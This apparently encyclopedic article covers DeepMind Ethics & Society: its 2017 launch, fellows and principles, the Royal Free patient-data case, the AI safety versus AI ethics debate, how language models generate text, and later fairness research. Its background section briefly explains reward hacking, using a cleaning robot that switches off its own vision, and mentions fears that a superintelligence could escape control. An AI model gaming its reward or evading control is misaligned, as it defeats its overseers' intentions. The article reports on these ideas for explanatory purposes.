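# DeepMind Ethics and Society and its taxonomies of language model harms

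## Background: DeepMind, two approaches to AI risk, and language models

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit that the London artificial intelligence company DeepMind opened in October 2017 to study the effects of AI on society. In December 2021 a group of DeepMind researchers, including the unit's co-founder Sean Legassick, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a long report on what could go wrong with programs that generate text. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published a revised version the following June, titled *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. A taxonomy divides a subject into named groups, so that a reader can see which things belong together and notice what is missing. This one divides 21 risks into six areas.

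### DeepMind and its private ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. They wanted to build general-purpose AI at a time when most AI programs did one job. They started with video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Their software received the pixels on the screen but no rules, and learned to play by trial and error.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put at $400 million to $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The founders wanted a say over what Google could do with their work. 9to5Google, drawing on a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the agreement, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property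 unilaterally, and an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created, meaning a system that could match people at all kinds of intellectual work. This account of the agreement comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal.

Google and DeepMind set up a board but declined to say who sat on it. Its membership was still secret more than three years later, as Quartz complained in the full title of *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. The journalist Natasha Lomas, whose criticism appears in Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society*, asked the company to publish the names or at least explain why it would not. Suleyman said that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which Quartz put 10 to 30 years away. By then DeepMind was already working in hospitals. In February 2016 it had set up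 a separate panel of nine outside experts for that work, but the panel did not prevent a public row.

### The Royal Free case

In July 2015 clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of hospitals in Britain's public health service, approached DeepMind for help with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill if staff miss the signs. This led to a phone app called Streams. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the app checked test results automatically and, when it found a problem, alerted the right clinician and showed the patient's previous conditions. DeepMind received the complete health records of all 1.6 million patients who had attended three hospitals over more than five years for this project, according to *The Ethical Digital Surgeon*.

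The trust announced the app in February 2016 without saying how much data it involved, or what kind. The journalist Hal Hodson reported those details. The records covered HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions, according to the legal study *Private by default*. Powles and Hodson (2017) then examined the case in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, an academic study of privacy and corporate power. They pointed out that the trust itself had said acute kidney injury affected about one patient in six, so it was hard to see why DeepMind needed everyone else's records.

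On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients could not reasonably have expected the trust to use their information in this way, and that the trust should have been far more open with them. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the ICO also found that the trust had not shown why it needed to hand over 1.6 million records, and that its agreement with DeepMind did too little to minimise the transfer.

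The ICO could fine offenders up to £500,000, but it instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to put the project on a proper legal footing, respect patients' confidentiality, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The audit concluded that neither the trust nor DeepMind had acted unlawfully. In 2023 the High Court also dismissed a claim against Google on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, because they had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy. The claim concerned misuse of private information, a separate branch of law, so the judgment did not affect the ICO's findings under the Data Protection Act.

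The ruling was against the hospital trust, but when DeepMind announced its ethics unit three months later, some reporters treated the case as DeepMind's own disgrace. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) suggested that an in-house ethics team could help steer the company away from misusing its technology. Quartz found no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. AFP's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) instead connected the launch with growing fears that AI could slip out of human control.

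### AI safety and AI ethics

According to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, researchers were split into two camps when the political philosopher Iason Gabriel joined DeepMind in 2017. The "AI safety" camp worried about a future superintelligence, while the "AI ethics" camp studied present harms such as biased facial recognition. Gabriel later tried to bridge the two.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could do immense good or cause a catastrophe, and that it might be too late to correct its goals once it was built, so the research has to come first. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have reason to use up everything within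 reach, including people, even without malice. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and cause human extinction.

In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned these fears into an engineering agenda. One of its running examples is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean the room, a harmful side effect of a reasonable goal. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, which researchers call reward hacking. The other three problems are how people can supervise the robot without checking everything it does, how it can try new methods without doing damage, and how it can cope in a building unlike the one it trained in. These problems can arise without a superintelligence, and programmers could start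 working on them straight away.

The AI ethics researchers began with systems already used to judge people. In the same year, Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, a study of COMPAS, a program that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. They compared the program's scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker disputed the analysis, and researchers have argued ever since about which measure of fairness such a score should meet.

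When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal. AI ethics researchers, as Roytburg and Miller describe them, look at the history and institutions that the system reflects. With COMPAS, they would examine the police who made the arrests and the courts that relied on the scores, as well as the software. They call this approach *sociotechnical*. It treats a harm as the joint product of a technical system and the people and institutions around it. A better algorithm may then be only part of the remedy, so these researchers also call for regulation and for giving the people affected a part in the design. Powles and Hodson's study of the Royal Free project takes this approach, focusing mostly on who obtained the records and on what authority.

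Critics of AI safety say that it diverts money, talent and attention to unlikely future disasters while people already harmed by biased systems, many of them from marginalised groups, wait for help. Engineers complain that AI ethicists who demand "justice" or "inclusivity" seldom specify what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge between the two camps. The criticism of AI safety depends on the assumption that the people and money now going to long-term risks would otherwise go to present harms, which is hard to check. The engineers' complaint is weaker where a researcher has measured the harm, as Angwin and colleagues did, because programmers can try to close a measured gap in error rates.

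Safety researchers and AI ethics researchers also disagree about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is right. These can be very different. Safety researchers have mostly treated alignment as a control problem, that of making the system reliably follow the intended goal. AI ethics researchers ask whose goal it is and who had no part in choosing it.

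To measure how separate the two groups had remained, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keyword, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection had used vocabulary from both fields. It seems that many researchers wrote about both subjects but seldom with people from the other camp. The data begin three years after DeepMind opened its unit, so they are only indirect evidence about 2017.

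DeepMind had people in both the safety and ethics camps. In a review of its year, DeepMind (2017) mentioned an established technical safety team, which worked to keep future systems dependable and under "meaningful human control", and the new ethics unit. The unit's leaders wrote more like the ethics camp. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that "technology is not value neutral".

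### What a language model does

Four years later the company's researchers were writing about a particular technology. A language model is a system trained to assign probabilities to sequences of words. In the notation that Weidinger and colleagues use, it represents

p(w1, w2, ..., wn)

where w1 is the first word, w2 the second, and so on up to the last, wn. (In practice the units are "tokens", which can be words or pieces of words.) The model learns these probabilities from a large body of text, such as books and web pages. A sequence that resembles the training text gets a high probability and a jumble of words gets a very low one.

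To generate text, it helps to break the formula into steps:

p(w1, ..., wn) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × ... × p(wn | w1, ..., wn−1)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives these probabilities for the next word (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Probability |
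|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.5 |
| Canberra | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 |

The model produces only this table, and a separate step picks the word. If the program always picks the most probable word, it writes "Sydney" every time. If it samples, drawing a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, it writes "Canberra" in four runs out of ten and a wrong answer in the other six. Either way, it adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again to get a new table.

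The capital of Australia is Canberra. "Sydney" is more probable in the example because people write about Sydney more often, and some of them mistakenly call it the capital. The formula doesn't measure truth. Language models get so much right because true statements are often the probable ones, but a false statement can be more probable when the correct answer is rare or the error is common. Weidinger and colleagues cite a real case in which GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was an obscure one, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop.

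Fairness is a separate problem, because a text can be unfair without containing a false sentence. For example, a model continuing "The surgeon put on" might give "his" a probability of 0.7, "her" 0.2 and "their" 0.1, because the books and web pages it learned from mostly describe male surgeons. Sampling from these probabilities would reproduce the imbalance across thousands of stories. Always choosing the most probable word would make it worse, raising the share of "his" from 70% to 100% and leaving no women surgeons. Weidinger and colleagues point out more generally that a model that faithfully mirrors harmful language in its training data can reproduce the harm.

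Developers can work against this by training the model further towards some other objective, changing how the program picks words, or altering the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A prompt can also turn a language model into a *conversational agent*, which holds a dialogue with a person. The program supplies the person's message as the opening words, and the model continues with a likely reply. The reply still comes from a table of probabilities, but the person reads it as an answer to a question. Weidinger and colleagues expected one risk of this to grow as models improved, because good answers on some subjects may lead people to believe false ones on others.

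## The 2017 launch: staff, outside fellows, principles and research questions

DeepMind announced the unit on 3 October 2017 in a blog post by the unit's leaders, Sean Legassick and Verity Harding. Both came from policy jobs rather than AI research. According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, and then a policy manager at DeepMind, where Legassick was a policy adviser.

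The two aims Legassick and Harding gave the unit were to help the people who build AI act ethically and to help everyone else foresee and influence its effects. For the first, the staff would have to work alongside DeepMind's engineers and persuade them to build things differently. The second would require writing for governments, charities and the public, who couldn't change DeepMind's software but could decide where to allow it.

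Their claim that technology is not value neutral is a reason for the first aim. For example, the designers of a program that tells nurses which patients to see first have to choose how sensitive to make it. A more sensitive program will catch more of the sick patients but also send nurses to more healthy ones. No formula can determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one patient, so the designers make a value judgement whether or not they notice it. Legassick and Harding wanted technologists to take responsibility for such choices and to build in protections from the beginning.

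They also credited three researchers outside the company: Julia Angwin, for the study of COMPAS scores; Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now group, which studies the social effects of technology; and the law professor Ryan Calo. According to Science Trends, Crawford and Calo had warned that there was no agreed way to measure the lasting effects of autonomous systems on the people who live with them. The post named no AI safety researcher, although its starting premise was that people should keep "meaningful human control" of every AI application.

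### Staff and partners

The unit opened with eight full-time staff. DeepMind planned to have 25 within a year and to publish the first research in 2018, IBTimes UK reported. (Science Trends counted six staff, perhaps confusing them with the six outside advisers.)

DeepMind had been preparing the unit for about 18 months, since around April 2016. The Information Commissioner did not rule on the Royal Free case until July 2017, so the unit cannot have begun as a response to that ruling, though some of the coverage might suggest it did. But journalists had started asking about the patient records in 2016, so the case may still have influenced the plans.

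Nine universities, charities and other non-profit organisations joined as partners. BrainStation's *DeepMind’s New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* named two of them: the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, and a policy institute at the University of Bath. The day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's academy of sciences, announced that it and DeepMind would put on a series of public lectures in 2018 about AI research and how companies and public institutions should respond to it.

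The RSA, a British charity that promotes social reform, planned with DeepMind to run citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence, discuss it and advise on what to do. The jurors would consider AI in criminal justice and in democratic debate, using scenarios that put them in the position of someone facing the decision. The RSA's examples included the use of risk scores to decide whether a defendant gets bail, and a company building psychological profiles of voters from their Facebook data so that campaigns could tailor advertisements to them.

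A reader asked the RSA how independent the project would be from DeepMind and its parent company. A staff member replied that the RSA was running it independently and would appoint its own advisory board, which "should address any concerns about commercial influence". But according to the announcement above this reply, the RSA and DeepMind would "co-produce" the events. An advisory board can protect a jury's conclusions, but the organisers have already influenced the discussion by choosing the subject, the scenarios and the experts.

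### The six fellows

The unit also had six unpaid outside advisers, whom it called fellows. The best known was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had warned about superintelligence. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) listed all six and mistakenly called Bostrom a physicist.

Three of the others worked on economics and development. Diane Coyle was an economics professor at the University of Manchester. James Manyika was a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and chaired its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, was a senior adviser to the United Nations and had spent much of his career on poverty in developing countries.

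Edward Felten was a computer scientist at Princeton University who also taught public affairs. Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, did not work in AI, but she had experience getting governments with conflicting interests to sign an agreement, which any international rules on AI would require.

Legassick and Harding valued the fellows for "the diversity of thought they represent". The six included a philosopher worried about human extinction and economists who studied jobs and growth. None had made discrimination their main subject, although the launch post's first example of good research was Angwin's work on racism.

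DeepMind said that the fellows would "help provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program". They had also helped write the unit's principles, along with other academics and people from civil society. Because they had jobs elsewhere, they could criticise DeepMind without risking their salaries.

Their formal powers seem to have ended there. "Oversight" in DeepMind's sentence refers to the unit's research plans, not the company's products. Neither DeepMind nor the reporters who covered the launch described any right to block a project, inspect unpublished work or demand a reply. If DeepMind had started another hospital project like Streams, a fellow who disliked it would first have had to find out about it, and could then have complained to Harding and Legassick or to a newspaper.

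Science Trends reported that a panel including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Mike Bracken, a former digital chief of the British government, would review the unit's conclusions. This appears to be a mistake, because Horton and Bracken sat on the separate panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work.

### The five principles

The unit published five principles for its work:

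- *Social benefit.* AI should serve the social and environmental good of the whole world. Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* added that the unit would look for ways to make societies fairer and more equal, and cited studies of racial bias in the courts.
- *Rigorous and evidence-based.* The unit would submit its research to peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal publishes it, and would welcome criticism.
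- *Transparent and open.* The unit would say whom it worked with and what it funded. It would not try to influence the results of research it paid for.
- *Diverse and interdisciplinary.* It would bring in people from many fields and with different points of view, not only technical experts.
- *Collaborative and inclusive.* It would support public and academic discussion of AI. TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* went further and said that public opinion would feature in all developments, but the other accounts promised only a dialogue.

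Most of these principles would be hard to break. Researchers could claim some social benefit for almost any study of AI, and a unit with one philosopher and one lawyer could call itself interdisciplinary. The principles did not specify who would decide whether the unit had followed them, or what would happen if it had not.

The promise on funding was more precise. DeepMind's grants would be unrestricted, so recipients could spend the money as they chose, and outside collaborators would have to disclose what they had received from the unit. A company that gives an unrestricted grant can't demand a favourable result or stop a paper from coming out, but it still chooses whom to fund and whether to fund them again. A researcher who hopes for a second grant might soften their criticism of DeepMind without being asked to.

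Disclosure would at least let readers take this into account, but it is more useful if it includes the amounts, because readers can't tell from a list of names whether a donor paid for one workshop or half the department. When the New Statesman (2019) looked into technology companies' funding of ethics research, DeepMind said it was proud to have supported the University of Oxford through several "unrestricted donations". The Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the internet's effects on society, told the magazine that it listed its corporate supporters on its website, but refused to say how much each of its grants from Google was worth. Those grants came from Google and not necessarily from the unit, so the refusal does not show that DeepMind broke its promise.

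### The research questions

The unit also published six "key ethical challenges", each covering several questions, and asked for comments on them. For each challenge, the table gives the main question in everyday language and lists the fellows with the closest expertise.

| Challenge | Main question | Closest fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, transparency and fairness | Who may use people's data, can they find out how, and does the system treat them fairly? | Felten |
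| Economic impact | Who gains and who loses when machines do more of the work? | Coyle, Manyika |
| Governance and accountability | Who sets the rules, and who answers for the damage when a system fails? | Felten |
| Managing AI risk | How can people prevent misuse and unintended consequences? | Bostrom |
| AI morality and values | Which values should a system follow, and who should choose them? | Bostrom |
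| Complex challenges | How can AI help with problems such as climate change? | Figueres, Sachs |

Fairness is hard to achieve because a program can discriminate by race even if it isn't given anyone's race. Science Trends gave the example of data on housing or schools. If Black and white families tend to live in different districts, a program that marks people down for their address will mark down more Black applicants. Engineers call such information a *proxy*. Science Trends suggested removing the proxies, but many useful facts about a person are related to race to some degree, and removing them all might leave the program with little data to use. Engineers would also need to know the applicants' race to find the proxies, and they may have decided not to collect it to protect privacy. Fairness and privacy can therefore conflict, although they are aims under the same heading.

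The economic question was partly about automation and partly about who would own the benefits. In *DeepMind’s Mustafa Suleyman*, an article published three months after the launch, Suleyman (2018) said AI could help overcome economic inequality or make it worse, depending on how its benefits were shared. He also criticised his own industry for replacing difficult judgements with metrics that are easy to count. For example, a social network can count the "likes" a post receives, but the count is a poor measure of what being liked means to the person who wrote it, or how it affects their self-esteem.

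The unit grouped deliberate misuse and accidents under risk. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval, were an obvious case of misuse. Suleyman had recently joined 115 other technology figures from 26 countries in asking the UN to ban them. Quartz listed these weapons among the subjects the unit would study.

BrainStation quoted another question from the list, about the new risks to society when AI systems "begin to interact with each other and with existing human systems". For example, two online booksellers might let programs set their prices. One program always charges 1% less than the rival seller to win customers, while the other always charges 25% more because its seller has better reviews. Each time both programs update, the price rises by almost 24% (0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375), so a £10 book costs about £700 after 20 rounds. An engineer who tested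 either program alone would find nothing wrong, because each does what its owner asked.

The unit also asked how people could remain in control. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a person can't approve every change of a city's traffic lights, because that would defeat the purpose of automating them. With medicines, a hospital might have staff check every decision at first, then fewer as the system proved reliable. Twenty years later, the system might be handing out 95% of the medicine unsupervised. If a software bug then made it choose the wrong drug, the staff might not notice in time, because it had been right thousands of times before. The launch post's phrase "meaningful human control" leaves open how much checking is enough, and Legassick and Harding acknowledged that working out what it meant in practice would take research.

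### Where existential risk fitted in

None of the six headings mentioned human extinction or superintelligence. Nick_Robinson, a commenter on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about existential risk, noticed that DeepMind had classified "AI risk" under "misuse and unintended consequences". That heading was broad enough to cover both a superintelligence that destroyed humanity and a faulty traffic light, and it didn't show which the unit thought more urgent.

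Alignment did not have its own heading either. In the published list, the question of how to make a system do what its designers intend came under risk, and whose intentions it should follow came under morality and values. This matched the division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers.

Other people at DeepMind also worked on these subjects. *We want AI to benefit the world*, a later page on the company's website, describes "technical safety" separately from Ethics & Society. The safety teams worked on *specification* (giving a system the right goal), *robustness* (keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and *assurance* (monitoring and controlling it). General AI was left to the private ethics board, so the new unit had mostly AI's effects on society to study. The short treatment of existential risk therefore seems to reflect a division of labour more than a judgement that the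 risk was small.

The unit's published agenda covered the loss of jobs and privacy far more than robots seizing power. Much of the press had expected a different focus, and both IFLScience and the New York Post presented the unit as a defence against robot overlords.

### The argument over independence

The most common objection was that DeepMind wanted to make money from AI while paying for research into whether AI was harmful. Silicon Republic reported that the journalist Natasha Lomas asked who was funding the unit and how it would stay impartial. Even if the staff were completely honest, their employer could influence which questions they studied. For example, a careful paper on DeepMind's next hospital contract might cost the company money, while one on bias in American courts would embarrass somebody else.

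The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' blog post *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (dated 2023, but published in the days after the launch) compared the unit with an independent institution proposed by an official of techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The institution would advise on data and AI and be modelled on the Nuffield Council. The Council expected DeepMind's unit to be an important source of knowledge, but argued that a unit inside a Google company would lack the independence needed to win public confidence. It hoped for advice from bodies such as the Royal Society instead.

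This is a good argument against using the unit in place of an independent body, but a weaker one against having the unit at all, because an outside institution might struggle to see what DeepMind was building or to change it before release. Outside bodies also had ties to DeepMind. The Royal Society, for example, had just agreed to put on lectures with the company.

Reporters disagreed about whether the unit would examine DeepMind itself, where an internal unit would make the most difference. SiliconANGLE said it would write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work. Quartz saw no indication that it would scrutinize the company. The launch post partly supports SiliconANGLE's account, since the unit could hardly help technologists put ethics into practice without advising DeepMind's own engineers. But the post did not require the engineers to ask for that advice or follow it.

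Suleyman had expected the criticism. Science Trends quoted him as saying that people would ask, "Isn't this just in-housing", and that he shared the usual critics' concerns. He also admitted that in a year he might find parts of the design wrong. He asked for some patience with the experiment but did not offer the critics any new power over it.

Some of the scepticism came from the industry's record. Quartz complained that large technology companies had made a show of ethics for a year and produced little of value. Its example was the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon and others had formed to develop good practice. Quartz said the group had done little since May except retweet its board members. But in his 2018 article, Suleyman praised the group for bringing companies together on an equal footing with campaigners such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

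DeepMind already had a private ethics board, and Gizmodo Australia remarked that it was hard to tell what the board had done in the three and a half years since Google promised it. DeepMind answered that the board dealt with a different subject, general AI, and that the new unit would publish all its research openly. Open publication was an improvement, because outsiders could check the unit's papers for mistakes, but it did not explain why the board members' names had to stay secret. If general AI was as important as DeepMind believed, the public had more reason to know who was supervising it. In the same article, Suleyman himself wrote that the technology sector had often preferred to solve problems unilaterally, and called for new ways of making decisions that directly included the public.

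## The unit's work and its place inside Google, 2018 to 2026

DeepMind does not seem to have released a later headcount for the unit, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached the planned 25 staff. The public events DeepMind had promised took place.

### The lectures and the citizens' jury

The Royal Society held the lectures in 2018 under the title *You and AI*. Hassabis spoke about the history and prospects of the technology, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork about mathematical definitions of fairness, Kate Crawford about bias and power, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz about jobs and inequality. DeepMind paid for the series, which included two known critics of the technology industry, Crawford and Stiglitz. The Royal Society considered the lectures part of its policy work on machine learning, in which it had already called for "careful stewardship" of the technology.

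Anybody can still watch recordings of the lectures, but their other results are harder to establish. The Royal Society wanted to open a conversation, but a lecture audience gets only a few minutes for questions at the end, and neither partner seems to have published an account of what people asked or what DeepMind did in response.

The unit's project with the RSA led to a report, *Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement*, which the charity published in May 2018. It included a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain. Only 32% knew that organisations were using AI to help make decisions, and only 9% knew that this happened in criminal justice. About 60% opposed using it there. Most respondents were giving a first reaction to a practice they hadn't heard of, and the RSA wanted to use a citizens' jury to find out what people would think after several sessions with the evidence.

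The jurors discussed the conditions, if any, under which automated decisions would be acceptable. In 2019 the RSA turned the experience into the project's main product, *Democratising Decisions about Technology*, a toolkit for other organisations that want to hold their own jury. For example, a council could use it to consult residents before buying software to rank housing applications.

DeepMind risked little by taking part. It did not sell bail software or political advertising, so a jury could condemn both without hurting the company's business. A jury on hospital records would have been a harder test. Neither partner seems to have reported that DeepMind changed its own work because of what the jurors said.

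### Early research on fairness

The unit's research is harder to count than its events because DeepMind's ethics staff often wrote with colleagues from other teams and usually listed their affiliation only as "DeepMind". William Isaac, a social scientist in the ethics team, co-wrote several of the papers closest to the 2017 agenda.

In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), Isaac and the DeepMind researcher Silvia Chiappa considered a college that admits female applicants at a lower rate than male applicants. If women apply more often to departments that reject most people, gender affects admission through the choice of department, even when every department treats men and women alike. Whether this is unfair depends on why the women chose those departments. The college may have done nothing wrong if they preferred the subjects, but if schools had steered them away from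 the alternatives, the gap reflects an earlier injustice.

The admission figures are the same in both cases, so no test that uses only those figures can tell them apart. Chiappa and Isaac proposed drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and having people judge which routes from gender to admission are unfair. An engineer can then measure how much of the gap comes from those routes. They applied the same reasoning to COMPAS, where the arrest records behind the scores partly reflect where police choose to patrol. Designers using this method still have to make a value judgement, but they must write it down. The method also depends on the diagram being right, which is often hard to check.

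### *Decolonial AI*

Isaac wrote his next major paper, on power between countries, with Shakir Mohamed, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png of the University of Oxford. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) started from a distinction made by scholars of empire. *Colonialism* is the rule of one country over another, and most of it ended in the twentieth century. *Coloniality* is the surviving set of habits, institutions and economic ties that still favour the former rulers. *Decolonial AI* argued that AI could carry these patterns forward without anyone intending it, and sorted the ways this happens into three groups.

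Their first group is *algorithmic oppression*, in which automated decisions keep one social group below another. Predictive policing is an example. A program trained on past arrests sends officers back to the districts where they made those arrests. They make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The people in those districts usually have the least say over whether the police buy the program.

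*Algorithmic exploitation* covers the use of poorer people as cheap labour or test subjects. AI systems need people to label their training data, for instance by drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs. Companies often send this work to countries with low wages and weak labour laws, and the profits go elsewhere. The paper's example of testing is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tried out its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in Britain and the United States. It chose those countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Researchers use the term *ethics dumping* for exporting a practice that would meet more resistance at home.

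*Algorithmic dispossession* is a loss of control. A few wealthy countries and companies write most of the guidelines and standards for AI, and countries in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia have to live with them. The category also includes charitable projects. A foreign team that brings an AI system for farming to a poor country may do some good, but it may also leave the country dependent on a supplier it can't replace, for a problem the farmers would not have put first.

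The paper proposes three remedies, which the authors call tactics:

- *A critical technical practice.* Engineers should question the assumptions of their field as part of their ordinary work. In AI safety, for instance, they should ask whose values they are aligning a system with.
- *Reverse tutelage.* Knowledge has usually travelled from the imperial centre to the colonies. The authors wanted AI researchers at the centre to learn from people elsewhere, through dialogue between cultures, better documentation of data and models, and design work in which the affected communities take part.
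- *Renewed political communities.* AI researchers should act in solidarity with the people affected instead of as their benefactors. The authors pointed to grassroots groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine learning researchers that Mohamed helped to found.

Low pay for data labelling is bad wherever it happens, and a labour lawyer could object to it without mentioning empire. The best reason "Decolonial AI" gives for including colonial history is that it helps with foresight. The history suggests looking for the next harm in places with weak legal protection and little influence over the rules, and it warns that well-meaning outsiders can still do damage. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with selected cases and does not test whether former colonies fare worse than other poor countries.

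The paper's remedies are also much vaguer than its diagnosis. It does not specify how a company should choose which communities to consult, or what should happen when a community rejects a profitable product. The paper's influence on later work at DeepMind is clearer. Isaac also co-wrote the 2021 report on language models, where a recurring question is which groups will bear a harm.

### Fairness when nobody records the trait

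Mohamed also co-wrote a more technical paper, *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021). It pointed out that most research on fair algorithms concerned race and legal gender, which organisations often record. Few employers or banks record sexual orientation, and records of gender identity are often missing or wrong.

Common fairness tests compare groups. *Demographic parity*, one of the simplest, requires a program to give a favourable decision equally often in each group:

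P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

D = 1 means a favourable decision, and A is the person's group. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison but only among qualified people (Q = 1):

P(D = 1 | Q = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Q = 1, A = b)

Nobody can calculate either side without knowing A. Suppose a program screens 900 straight and 100 gay job applicants (the numbers are invented) and shortlists half of the straight applicants but only 30% of the gay ones. The employer, who has no record of anyone's orientation, sees only that the program shortlisted 480 of 1,000 people, or 48%, a figure that a fair program could also produce.

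An obvious solution is to have software guess the missing trait. If the guess is right for 90% of the people in each group, and its mistakes have nothing to do with who gets shortlisted, the employer would see this:

| | Straight | Gay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shortlisting rate | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Rate using the guesses | 49.8% | 40% | 9.8 points |

The software correctly labels 90 gay people as gay, but it also labels 90 straight people as gay because straight people far outnumber gay people. Half of the "gay" group is then straight, so half of the discrimination goes undetected.

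Tomasev and colleagues had a more serious objection to guessing. Even if the guesses are wrong, a list of people whom software labels as gay puts them in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality, and elsewhere they can lose their jobs or families. They discussed a well-known 2018 study that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Critics had replied that the software was probably picking up grooming, glasses and camera angles, but a police force might use such a tool anyway.

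Asking people directly is safer if they can refuse, but those with the most to fear are the most likely to refuse, which skews the sample. Some people are also unsure how to describe themselves, or change their description over time. The paper therefore distinguishes data that happen to be missing from traits that may be impossible to measure because there is no fixed category to record.

The harms can be ordinary. For example, the paper cites a study in which Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity", rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use words among themselves that would be insults from a stranger. A website that deleted high-scoring comments would silence them, and an audit by race or legal gender might not detect the problem. AI could also help the same communities, for instance by identifying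 patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV, but flagging those patients on a doctor's computer may also expose them.

The paper discusses several ways to work around the missing label. *Individual fairness* requires a program to treat similar people similarly, so it needs no groups, but somebody still has to define "similar". If one applicant has volunteered at a gay charity and another at a sports club, the designers must decide that this difference doesn't matter. *Counterfactual fairness* asks whether the decision would have been the same had the person been straight. This is hard to answer because orientation may have affected where someone lives, whom they know and which jobs they applied for.

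A third method trains the program to do as well as possible for whichever sizeable group it serves worst, without naming the group, which protects people's privacy. But that group may turn out to be people with unusual handwriting, for example, and a small minority may fall below the method's minimum group size. Tomasev and colleagues therefore wanted queer people to help design and test systems, since they may recognise harms that don't show up in the statistics.

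These papers addressed the questions about fairness and values in the unit's 2017 agenda, as did a 2020 paper on alignment by Iason Gabriel. The unit's staff seem to have published much less on jobs and climate change, two subjects for which it had recruited fellows.

### How the unit's name disappeared

Meanwhile DeepMind was losing some of the arrangements that had kept it separate from Google. In November 2018 it announced that the team behind Streams, its hospital app, would join Google Health. Soon afterwards the company abolished the outside panel that had reviewed its health work, which could publish criticism but had no power to prevent its own closure.

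Suleyman, who had publicly defended the ethics unit, went on leave in August 2019 and took a job at Google at the end of that year. Harding also left, and later ran a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. Legassick stayed at least long enough to help write the language model report of December 2021.

DeepMind does not seem to have announced closing or renaming the unit. By the early 2020s its researchers mostly described themselves as members of an ethics research team, or just of DeepMind, and the name "Ethics & Society" appeared mainly in accounts of the past. The group may have carried on under a plainer name, or managers may have divided it up.

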